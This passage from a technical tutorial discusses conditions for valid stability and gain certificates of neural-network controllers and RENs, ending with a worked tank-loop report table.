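The two trajectories meet, but then alternate between 2.76 and 2.93 forever. A resting point would have to satisfy both x = 0.7x + 1 and x = 0.6x + 1, which is impossible. The constant b cancels when we subtract one trajectory from the other, so the incremental LMI cannot detect this oscillation.

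The missing condition is that at least one trajectory converges. All the others must then converge to the same point. A contracting model whose equations do not change with time meets this condition under any constant input, so a REN settles. The conclusion fails when the loop contains a component that varies with time, which many descriptions of uncertainty allow.

### Conditions behind a valid bound

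The model must be well-posed, or the next state is not defined. To ensure this, Calafiore and El Ghaoui replace every weight between the neurons by its absolute value and require the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix to be below 1. This also guarantees that repeated substitution will find the neurons' outputs, which took at most 25 rounds in their example. The test can be too strict. It rejects a single ReLU that feeds itself with a weight of −5, although w = max(0, c − 5w) has exactly one solution for every c.

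The bound holds only in the region the proof covers. The controller u = −sat(1.5x) works for every starting state between −1 and 1, but from 2.1 the state moves to 2.15 and then grows without limit. Limits on the control signal also need a proof. Calafiore and El Ghaoui point out that clipping the signal at sampled states during training does not show that the controller respects the limit everywhere.

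A solver's answer is approximate, so it may slightly violate the inequality it was meant to satisfy. For example, the system x⁺ = 1.0000001x is unstable. With P = 1, its LMI requires 1.0000001² − 1 to be negative, but it is about 0.0000002. A solver that tolerates errors up to 0.000001 would accept it. Requiring a margin and then checking the matrix separately guards against this. Calafiore and El Ghaoui rounded their P and Λ to four decimals and recomputed the largest eigenvalue, which was −0.0000223. Ordinary rounding errors in such a small calculation are many orders of magnitude smaller than that, so the certificate is valid.

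No numerical check helps if the constraints are false, as some were in the original LipSDP-Network.

Finally, the model has to describe the real plant well enough. If the tank's own factor is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the loop's gain is 20 instead of 10. At 1.01, large deviations grow without limit and no finite gain exists. For a network fitted to data, the certificate describes only the network. If a REN has a gain below 10 but a prediction error of 30%, the aircraft's structure may still have a gain of 10 or more.

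A proof can account for the mismatch if its size is known. The spacecraft certificate allows for thrusters whose force may be off by 5%. Gokhale and colleagues bound the effect on an observer that uses a slightly wrong model. If the observer contracts at rate c and the mismatch changes its rate of change by at most m, the estimation error eventually falls to about m/c or less. Faster contraction therefore reduces the effect of modelling errors.

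### What to report with a bound

A report should publish P and the multiplier so that anyone can repeat the eigenvalue check without a solver. It should also give the largest value found by search, to help readers judge how loose the bound may be. For a model with a built-in certificate, it should state whether the number is the prescribed bound or the smallest one that an LMI proves for the trained weights, and give the test error next to it. It should label any number from simulation as an estimate, as Calafiore and El Ghaoui do for a two-state system. In their simulations, a neural controller had an average cost of 1.36 over 200,000 random starting states, while the best linear controller they found had a cost of 3.35.

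For the tank loop, a complete report could look like this, with c standing for the size of the correction in the direction opposing x, so that u = −c:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Gain from the disturbance d to the deviation x, starting from rest |
| Certified bound | 10 |
| Largest ratio found | 9.96, with a constant disturbance of 100 |
| Model | x⁺ = 0.9x + u + d, with u = −0.5 tanh(tanh(2x)) |
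| Facts used about the network | c lies between 0 and x, so the whole controller is in the sector [0, 1] |
| Certificate | V = 10x², static multiplier with weight 10 |
| Range | All states and all disturbances |
| Well-posedness | The controller is feedforward |
| Numerical check | The left side of the gain inequality equals −(80/9)c² − 90(d − (0.9x − c)/9)², which is never positive |
| Real plant | The bound holds if the tank's own factor is between 0.1 and 0.9; at 0.95 the gain is 20 |
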